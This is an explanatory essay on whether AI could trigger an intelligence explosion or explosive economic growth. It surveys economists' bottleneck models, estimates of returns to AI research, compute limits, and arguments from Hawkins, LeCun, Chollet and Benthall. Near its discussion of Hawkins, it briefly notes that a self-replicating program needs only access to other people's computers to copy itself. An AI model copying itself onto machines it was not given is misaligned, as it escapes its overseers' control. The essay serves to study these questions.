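His estimate has not changed since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he again estimated that growth would rise from about 2 percent to 2.5. He repeated the figures in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview from shortly before the release of GPT-5.6. He said there that the revolution in coding had already arrived, and that he had moved two-thirds of his effort away from writing because he couldn't compete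 with the models for much longer. He expected AI to solve many of the Millennium Prize problems, which are open questions in mathematics, but asked what anyone would then do with the solutions. A proof raises living standards only after someone turns it into a product, which has to pass testing, comply with the law and overcome public distrust.

Cowen calls his half-point estimate a guess, and his argument about slow sectors doesn't fully account for it. If half the economy keeps growing at 2 percent and the whole grows at 2.5, the other half is growing at only 3. If that half grew at 10 percent, the whole economy would initially grow at 6. So Cowen must also think that AI will do little even for the sectors that use it well, or that their share of spending will shrink quickly. He cites the years from 1995 to 1998 as a precedent, when information technology raised US productivity growth by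 about half a point. The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), puts broadband's contribution to growth in the late 1990s at about a full point. Cowen concedes that AI is far better than the software of that time, but says its quality isn't the bottleneck.

That seems too strong, because an AI only has to wait for employees when it is helping them, not when it does the whole job. Sana's interviewer raised this objection, using call centres as an example. Cowen agreed that call centres would be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they are a small part of the economy and that progress would be slow, moving sector by sector.

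Cowen forecasts an extra half point of growth a year, which would leave the economy only 16 percent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. Yet he says people will look back and feel they have lived in two different worlds, because GDP misses some of what changes. A cure for pancreatic cancer lowers the price of a cure from infinity to some finite sum, and GDP growth doesn't capture that drop. An employee who writes a four-hour memo in ten minutes may take the rest of the time as leisure, which GDP doesn't count either. So a forecast of 2.5 percent growth could be consistent with dramatic change over the same three decades.

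Cowen also points to the markets, where interest rates and share prices showed no sign of very rapid growth in early 2025. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to name investments that follow from their views. Yglesias answers that the advice he got from such people was mostly bullish, and that tips such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia paid off well. This is fair evidence that AI is important, but a boom in chip shares doesn't show that investors expect the whole economy to take off. Cowen has said he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work.

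### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave this reasoning a mathematical form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat production as a large set of tasks that complement one another, so that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. As machines take over a task, its output becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Growth then comes to depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

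The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of the work in a research project 100 times as fast and leaves the other 10 percent unchanged. The whole project then goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9, times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would only raise this to 10. If AI speeds up 99 percent of the work instead, the same hundredfold gain makes the project 50 times as fast, and the ceiling is 100. The share of work left to humans therefore matters much more than the speed of the machines. But the ceiling doubles each time AI takes over half of the remaining work, and researchers can also rearrange a project so that it needs less of the slow part, for instance by running many quick simulations to choose one slow experiment.

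Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links, which delays the large gains. Weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one. Jones's example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

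In the journal version of his article, Jones says that annual growth might exceed 5 percent, rather than stay at 2 percent, if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. 冷眸 (2026) presents this version in Chinese in *AI与我们的经济未来*. Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he had finished the article, and he has worked there since the end of June 2026.

A companion paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimates how long the delay could last. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical essay, they find that AI could make output about 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. That gain adds under 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, less than even Cowen expects. Their model still includes an explosion, but they disagree with the optimists about how soon machines will take over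 the remaining tasks, which economic theory alone can't determine.

### Economists who expect explosive growth

Other economists reach the opposite forecast from much the same theory. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated what would happen once AI automated the vast majority of the tasks people now do. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range, though he thought it very likely that growth would pick up. To show how much "explosive" implies, he noted that ten years of growth at 20 percent would produce about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's 2 percent.

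The theoretical case for explosive growth starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but not more workers. With a fixed workforce, each added machine raises output by less than the last, which keeps growth slow. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines, running themselves, produces 40 cents of output a year, and the owners spend half of it on more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year before wear and tear, and output grows with it, even without new ideas. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the literature, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, whereas automating research might not.

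Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil hold a combination of views close to Hanson's. In a 2025 interview with Patel, they put human-level AI about three decades away and doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, but they expected explosive economic growth once AI could do most jobs.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, better AI speeds up research on software, chips and everything else, and the extra output pays for more research and more computers. Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that growth becomes explosive once AI does only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production. In one rough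 simulation with full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere, output goes to infinity within six years.

The 13 percent figure depends on the assumption, stated in the column, that slow tasks can't hold back the rest. The model keeps the share of spending on each task constant however cheap its output becomes. At the opposite extreme, where every product needs tasks in fixed proportions, doing 13 percent of them infinitely fast would raise output by a factor of 1/0.87, a one-time gain of 15 percent. Almost all of the difference between Davidson's forecast and Jones's comes from how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks are real and important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

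In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. But they reject an economic explosion. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 or 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They advise readers to ask first how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich would require growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would require 16.6 percent.

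Moll and Imas list five conditions for double-digit growth, all of which must hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of on personal services or scarce goods.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

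The second condition is the weak-link argument from the consumer's side. Coyle makes a related complaint that economists keep asking how much more AI will let people produce but rarely ask what they will want it for. She also cites Anthropic's scenarios, in which growth is 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year.

Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against explosive AI-driven growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through 2033, US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. At those odds, someone betting on fast growth can expect a profit if they think it more than 20 percent likely. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, sides with Moll in *A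 Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

### Returns to research

Slow hospitals and ministries can hold down GDP growth without slowing an AI company's research. Bostrom's claim is about that research, so the economists' objection applies to it only if bottlenecks slow the research too.

The main candidate is the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists measure its effect by the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the total effort required by 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before. But if AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the work also goes twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1),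 times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | Runaway within about 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | A straight line |

In Bostrom's formula, an r of 1 corresponds to constant recalcitrance, and an r of 0.5 to recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence. His worked example amounts to an infinite r, because ideas never get harder to find and constant effort yields a doubling every 18 months forever.

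Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from the available evidence that r for AI software could well be above 1. The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the central values of these estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

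Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, worked out what the averages would imply. They start from software progress doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and there were no other bottleneck, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

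One of the averages behind this looks odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect less than a doubling, because people duplicate one another's work. The most likely explanation is that something else was growing along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power rose steeply over the same years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. If one keeps their r of about 1.4 but assumes that twice the researchers bring exactly twice the progress, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is a small change. But if the same confusion has pushed the estimate of r from below 1 to above it, the speed-up does not happen.

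Other errors could have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones. Epoch AI, a research group, adds that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the rest may come from a few changes that bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, for example, helps big training runs much more than small ones, so a laboratory that couldn't get more chips would find fewer such improvements.

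### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad published the most systematic case against Bostrom's argument, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, in 2024. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until it exceeds the average human by orders of magnitude. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers has supplied it. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, a few slow steps can hold up a whole process, physics sets limits, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

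There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This seriously weakens Bostrom's worked example, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Over the roughly four decades they studied, transistor counts doubled about 20 times, while the 18-fold rise in research effort amounts to just over four doublings, which gives an r of nearly 5. If each new chip had brought a proportional increase in the number of chip designers, progress would have kept accelerating, even though each idea was harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower. Few fields look this favourable. Davidson and colleagues find much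 weaker diminishing returns in hardware than elsewhere, which is why hardware research has such a large effect in their model.

Physical limits would end an intelligence explosion, but if they are far above human level, an explosion could still happen before AI reaches them. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on the limits being close, and nobody knows where they are for software.

He notes that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in games such as chess and Go, but this depends on the scale. Players of these games use the Elo rating, on which each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore improves its odds against a given opponent exponentially, even though its rating rises linearly. Either number could be taken as the measure of its intelligence.

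But this also weakens the case of Thorstad's opponents. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that recent models avoid the question by tracking the cost of running AI. They describe an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, and nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. Thorstad was right that Bostrom had assumed the growth he needed to demonstrate. Thorstad's general reasons for doubt are less persuasive now that economists have tried to measure the relevant quantity for AI and found values on both sides of the threshold.

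### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Bottlenecks remain, and the most obvious one inside an AI company is computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If future systems were as good as expert researchers and needed no more computing power to run, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. But they would need chips to test many of their ideas, and the company would have no more chips than before.

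Whether that matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. A standard formula for combining two inputs is

effective research = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and ρ measures how well one replaces the other. Set C at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is positive, effective research also grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and effective research can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). At a ρ of −1 that ceiling is 2, at −0.5 it is 4 and at −0.2 it is 32.

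Economists have estimated ρ for other industries but have little evidence for AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data from AI research and got opposite answers. In the first, labour and computing power are substitutes, and an explosion looks possible. The second allows for the possibility that experiments may have to grow with the largest models, and in this version each input needs the other. More efficient algorithms don't help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size but increase the size of the largest models in the same proportion.

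Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Researchers often test an idea on small models and extrapolate, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such extrapolations. But some methods show their value only at full scale. An automatically generated summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill's discussion of their estimates, illustrates how much the difference matters. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third, the returns to labour alone are a third of the headline figure, so an r of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

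Part of this dispute is about what counts as an explosion. Whitfill and Wu define it as progress that accelerates without limit, which any negative ρ makes very hard. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a ρ of −0.2, which caps the speed-up of software progress at about 30 times. At that speed, a decade of software progress would take about four months, yet limited computing power would still have prevented an explosion by Whitfill and Wu's definition.

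Time is also a bottleneck. Ord points out that in the usual equations, every tiny improvement feeds into the next immediately, whereas AI systems improve in cycles. One system has to help build its successor before the successor can contribute. Reaching infinity by a fixed date would take infinitely many cycles, so the length of a cycle would have to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. In the table above, with an r of 2, the fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run today. If every doubling needed its own run, the acceleration would stop there, after nearly three years, and efficiency would keep doubling every three months.

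Ord's argument removes the infinity from the mathematics but still allows almost everything that worried Bostrom. Sixteenfold improvement a year is hardly gradual, and cycles of fixed length don't rule out further acceleration. If each three-month cycle adds the square of the system's current ability, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and passes three million within a year.

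In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study the loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces better models. They multiply the strengths of the links in this loop and roughly calculate that it is not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or more chips, though it appears to be getting stronger. Two of them, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They list shortages of data, chips and experiments that might end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, which is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power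 and measure how much less the teams with fewer chips discover.

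## Hawkins and LeCun: the argument from how learning works

The bottlenecks in the economists' models are mostly outside the AI, in regulators, laboratories and chip supplies. Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun base their arguments on what a mind has to do to learn. Hawkins argues that a larger or faster brain knows nothing until it has had experience, and that it can't gain experience faster than events in the world happen. If he is right, even a company with unlimited chips and a perfect learning algorithm couldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

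### Hawkins: every new brain starts out ignorant

Hawkins invented the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, and founded Numenta to study how the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns. In 2008 the magazine IEEE Spectrum asked him and other technologists about the singularity, the point at which machines start designing ever smarter machines. *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) reproduces his reply. If the word means that machines become extremely intelligent in a short time, he said, "it will never happen", because intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on brain size or algorithms. He ruled out only runaway growth, and still expected machines more intelligent than people, which he thought might come quickly.

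Hawkins also argued that exponential growth consumes exponentially more matter, energy and time, which are always limited. This seems weaker than the argument from experience, because a system can improve by using the same resources better. If software efficiency doubles every year, a data centre does 32 times as much work after five years on the same electricity. Physical limits would end this eventually, but as with Thorstad's version of the argument, it matters how far away they are.

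In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said he expected machines to become more intelligent "generation by generation" under ordinary economic pressures, so the singularity would happen over a period rather than as a single event. Like Hawkins, he thought bodies mattered. His tests for human-level AI included the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and he said machines might take ten years or a hundred to pass them.

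Hawkins's theory of the brain makes his doubts about an explosion a little surprising. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), he says that evolution produced one complicated learning circuit, the cortical column, about the size of a grain of rice, and copied it many times. The same circuit learns about both coffee cups and abstract concepts. He thinks scientists now understand it well enough that the remaining problems are engineering. His theory is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture of a compact general method that someone could find and scale up than to Hanson's of a mind made of many separately honed modules.

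But a new column starts with no knowledge. It learns an object's structure by moving a sensor over it, as a finger moves over a cup. Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) applies this to machines in a chapter on existential risk. In Shortform's summary of the argument, a machine gains knowledge by experimenting and gathering data, and physical processes limit how fast it can do either. One reader's notes on the book give watching natural processes and building observatories as examples.

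An AI might design a successor that thinks ten times as fast. If the successor needs to know how a battery holds up over two years of use, it can choose the test and interpret the results in a tenth of the time, but the test still takes two years. The next generation faces the same wait, so the cycle can't keep getting shorter and produce an explosion.

Hawkins himself points to a gap in this argument. He tells Fridman that a learner has to move through a world, "even if it's a virtual world", and describes a system that lives on the internet and moves by following links. Such a system gathers experience as fast as its computers and network connections allow. So on Hawkins's theory, the physical world limits how fast a machine learns only when the machine needs knowledge it can't get from a virtual or recorded world.

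New machines also don't all have to start out ignorant. Engineers can copy a trained AI system in minutes, whereas a child can't inherit what its parents learned. A successor with a different design may not be able to use the old system's internal settings, but it can learn from that system's answers and records, so no one has to repeat the slow experiments.

Hawkins also argues that AI won't run out of control because software can't add a register, a small storage slot in a processor, to the computer it runs on. This is true but has little bearing on Bostrom's argument, because an AI that does AI research would improve AI mainly by writing code and training new models, which it could do on existing chips.

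Hawkins does see a danger in self-replication. He says people should never create a self-replicating system, but he also thinks nobody in the next hundred years will build a factory that can mine its own materials and produce more factories. That is a demanding definition of self-replication, because a program needs only access to someone else's computers to copy itself, and Hawkins mentions computer viruses in the same conversation.

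Hawkins has been optimistic about timing. According to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he told an audience that progress was "incremental but also exponential" and that researchers would reverse engineer the cortex in less than five years. In 2021 he was still discussing the engineering problems that remained. He has since founded the non-profit Thousand Brains Project, which The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory* describes as an effort to turn his theory into AI that learns by sensing and moving. Life with Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent* introduces him as someone who regards deep learning as fancy pattern matching but expects AI that works like a brain to eventually surpass human intelligence.

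### LeCun: two doubts that come apart

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is also sceptical of today's systems. He ran AI research at Meta for years, then left to found AMI Labs, which works on alternatives to large language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports his view that current language models aren't intelligent. He thinks intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without having trained for them, rather than knowledge or learned skills, and he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

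LeCun's main criticism of language models is that they lack a model of the physical world. A world model predicts how a situation will change depending on what the system does. A robot with a good one can compare several ways of lifting a full glass before touching it. Language models learn from text, and people rarely write down what every child learns by handling and spilling things. LeCun therefore expects that AI will have to learn much of what it needs by watching and acting, as children do.

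If he is right about language models, the companies building them are further from human-level AI than they think, but there could still be an intelligence explosion. Of the five claims that people often treat as one, his argument casts doubt on the claim that an explosion is near, but doesn't address whether it would be fast or local.

A sudden jump could even be more likely if language models lack only a good world model. They would then fit Bostrom's case of a system that is ready except for one missing insight, and whoever found that insight could immediately combine it with existing data centres and training data.

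LeCun avoids this conclusion because he also believes that no single breakthrough will produce human-level AI. He expects a succession of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, which people will test and correct as they go. Only this part of his position counts against an explosion, and it does not depend on his views on language models. It resembles Hanson's claim that innovations are mostly small, though the transformer is a difficult case for both views.

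LeCun's test of intelligence has become harder to use against current models. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem was, by any ordinary standard, an answer to a question whose answer nobody knew. LeCun can reply that the model's training on a vast amount of mathematics had prepared it, but any human mathematician who proves a new theorem has also prepared. Current models still make silly mistakes, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. The paper adds that excellent results on one kind of task don't establish broad ability.

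Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that today's systems are strong at code and mathematics and that he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence seven years earlier. But according to The Decoder, he thinks they still can't learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. This supports Hawkins and LeCun's view of what is missing. If models could learn from experience, though, their learning might speed up a great deal, because thousands of copies of a model could each learn from different work and pool the results.

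### Chollet against the brain in a jar

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, stated the argument from experience much more fully in a 2017 essay. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky quotes most of the essay's main points and answers it almost line by line.

Chollet objects to the idea that intelligence is a "brain in jar" that can be improved on its own. He argues that minds develop together with a body, an environment and a culture. He cites reports that children who grew up in the wild never acquired language, and asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. On this view, improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to go faster.

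He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, or even solve most of its major problems. Their surroundings limit what they can do, and he expects the same to hold for a superhuman AI. Civilization as a whole, with its books, computers and accumulated mathematics, produces better AI. Like Vinding, he sees no reason why better brains should change the nature of this long-running process of self-improvement.

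Yudkowsky's best reply is that Chollet doesn't say how much experience a mind needs to get from general ability to a particular skill. Yudkowsky accepts that it needs some, but points out that this could be three days or three decades. An AI that could master an octopus's body in three days would hardly be slowed down. Hawkins doesn't give a number either.

The argument from geniuses is also weak. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model with slightly different trim. If a mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution could therefore hardly have built complex abilities that only a few people have, so the range of human talent is weak evidence of what a quite different design could do. He asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't also have shown that no animal could be much more capable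 than the cleverest chimpanzee.

Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem says, roughly, that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world supplies only a small and orderly part of all possible problems, and illustrates this with three ways of predicting a coin:

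- A fixed rule always gives heads a probability of 73 percent. It works perfectly for one particular coin and badly for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads next is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails this gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. It can learn the bias of any coin.
- A person can also notice that the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and predict the next toss almost with certainty. Laplace's rule never sees the pattern and settles on one-third.

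Each method handles more kinds of sequence than the one before, though none works on every possible sequence. An intelligence explosion requires only this ordinary kind of generality. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) similarly argues that arguments for an explosion require intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts do.

Chollet also claims that self-improving systems, such as science, make linear progress in practice, because bottlenecks and outside reactions cancel out the feedback. Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world GDP refutes this. He is right that the economy has grown exponentially, but exponential growth with a doubling time of decades isn't an explosion. Chollet needed only the weaker claim that feedback loops rarely produce runaway growth, which is compatible with the GDP figures.

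Chollet's weakest claim is that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast but who have ordinary computers. They would have to run smaller and quicker experiments, so he guesses that progress would be 50 times as fast instead of a thousand. Software that used to take two years would then take about two weeks. He guesses that making the computers a thousand times as fast, but not the researchers, would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. Nobody has measured either figure, and Vinding's example of researchers who wait overnight for their simulations suggests that faster thinking would help less than Yudkowsky guesses. But Chollet is right only if thinking speed has almost no effect on progress, which is hard to believe.

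Boaz Barak, in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title, which seems to have softened since. Yudkowsky replied to an essay on the "impossibility" of an intelligence explosion, but Vinding's *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017) lists it as "The implausibility of intelligence explosion".

Chollet later changed his mind about the pace of AI, though on a narrower question. He had designed the ARC-AGI tests, puzzles meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, which is close to LeCun's idea of intelligence. Models had taken four years to go from 0 to 5 percent on the first version, and then a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent. In December 2024, in a reaction quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet called this a "step-function increase" in capability and said that all intuitions about AI would need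 updating. A jump that large is hard to reconcile with smooth progress, and models have since done well on ARC-AGI-3 too. But the high score came from a setting that used 172 times as much computing power, and one big improvement in a model isn't evidence that the model can improve itself.

### Benthall's four limits on prediction

Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to replace such intuitions with a formal argument. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, begins with Bostrom's formula and lets both effort and recalcitrance grow with intelligence, I:

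dI/dt = (a·I + b) / (c·I + d)

Here a·I is the system's own effort and b is the effort of outside researchers. Recalcitrance starts at d and rises by c for every unit of intelligence. When I is large, b and d hardly matter, and the equation becomes the straight-line case of Bostrom's formula, with a growth rate of a/c.

Suppose a is 2, b is 10, c is 1 and d is 10. At the start, intelligence grows by 1 unit a year. When it reaches 10, it grows by 30/20, or 1.5 units a year. At 100 it grows by 210/110, or about 1.9, and the rate never reaches 2. If recalcitrance had stayed at 10, the rate at that point would have been 21 units a year and still rising. So if improvement gets harder in proportion to intelligence, there is no explosion even with the work of outside researchers.

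The formula alone can't show that improvement does get harder. For that, Benthall turns to prediction. He argues that getting more intelligent in any domain partly means getting better at predicting it, so if prediction is very hard to improve, a system can't improve itself explosively. He represents a predictor by Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H)·P(H) / P(D)

The rule multiplies the prior, which is the probability the predictor gave a hypothesis H before seeing the data D, by the probability of D if H were true. It then divides by the overall probability of D to get the new probability of H. A predictor can improve in four ways, and Benthall asks how far each can go.

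| What could improve | Where improvement ends | Can the system do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect calculation | Yes, up to that limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The limit of the hardware | Yes, until it needs new hardware |
| The prior | The true prior | No |
| The data | No known limit | No, it has to interact with the world |

To illustrate the last row with a coin again, suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 60 percent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After ten tosses with six heads, a perfect reasoner is only 55 percent sure that the coin is biased. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, it is 88 percent sure. A reasoner a million times as fast reaches the same figures, because only more tosses provide more evidence.

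Benthall concludes that a system trying to improve its predictions would mostly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings. If these get harder to obtain as the system grows, recalcitrance rises and the intelligence explosion doesn't happen. He admits this isn't decisive, but suggests that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can store and use data.

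This is the clearest version of the argument from experience, but it also shows where the argument stops working. Benthall proves that accuracy and speed have limits, but not that today's systems are near them. Exact Bayesian calculation is impossibly slow for most real problems, so practical systems use approximations, and a better approximation can improve them greatly. The prior is also less fixed in practice, because researchers influence what a neural network learns easily when they choose its design and training method. An AI could try many designs and keep the best. Strictly speaking, that is learning from data, as Benthall would say, but the AI would get the data by running programs.

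A larger omission is the work of discovering proofs, which real mathematicians spend their careers doing. A perfect Bayesian reasoner never has to do this work because it already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. In Benthall's table, all of mathematics falls under accuracy and speed, which a system can improve without any new facts about the world.

### Getting experience faster

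Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go in three days of playing against itself. It needed a vast amount of experience, as Hawkins would expect, but gained it at computer speed. Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass human skill at reasoning or science in a similar way. He says human civilization also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it had no outside teacher.

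That comparison leaves out the time it takes to learn from the physical world. People learned to farm and to smelt metal by experimenting with soil and ore, and a harvest took a season however clever the farmer was. AlphaGo Zero could learn quickly because its computer could simulate the game of Go perfectly.

Simulation extends the same method to environments that engineers understand fairly well. A simulated robot can fall over a million times before anyone builds the real one. This works best where people know the physical laws but calculating the consequences takes a lot of work, as with the flow of air over a wing. But a simulation can only reveal facts that follow from what its makers put in. If they get the friction of a floor wrong, the robot learns to walk on a surface unlike the real one.

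Parallel copies help with slow experiments by running many at once, though they can't shorten any single test. Suppose a project needs 1,000 tests of new materials, each lasting a week. One laboratory needs about 19 years to finish them. A thousand laboratories could finish in a week if nobody had to see one result before choosing the next test. If the tests come in ten rounds of 100, and each round depends on the last, a hundred laboratories finish in ten weeks and further laboratories don't help. So copies can turn 19 years of testing into weeks, but someone has to build the laboratories.

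The benefit of running many copies of an AI also depends on how well they work together. Yudkowsky describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky thinks the crowd did badly because speech is a slow way to connect brains. Copies of an AI could partly avoid this problem by exchanging what they have learned directly. But copies of one system may also have the same blind spots, in which case consulting a thousand of them would be little better than consulting one.

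A better learner can also get more out of other people's experience. Johannes Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records, without waiting for new observations. An AI that reads every scientific paper and database may find many such results. But Brahe had spent about two decades watching the sky, and Mars takes nearly two years to orbit the sun, so no amount of thought could have produced those records sooner. Nobody knows how many discoveries can still be made from existing data.

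### Where the world still sets the pace

The argument from experience is weakest in mathematics and programming. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and it can run a new program against a set of tests in seconds. An AI system can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from each one without acting in the physical world, limited only by computing power.

AI research is mostly of this kind, because its experiments are programs and their results appear on the computers that run them. This matters because Bostrom's explosion requires only an AI that is very good at improving AI, not one that knows everything. For that job, Hawkins's claim that learning takes time becomes a question of how long training runs take and how many chips they need. The economists raise the same question, and Hawkins's theory of the brain adds little to it.

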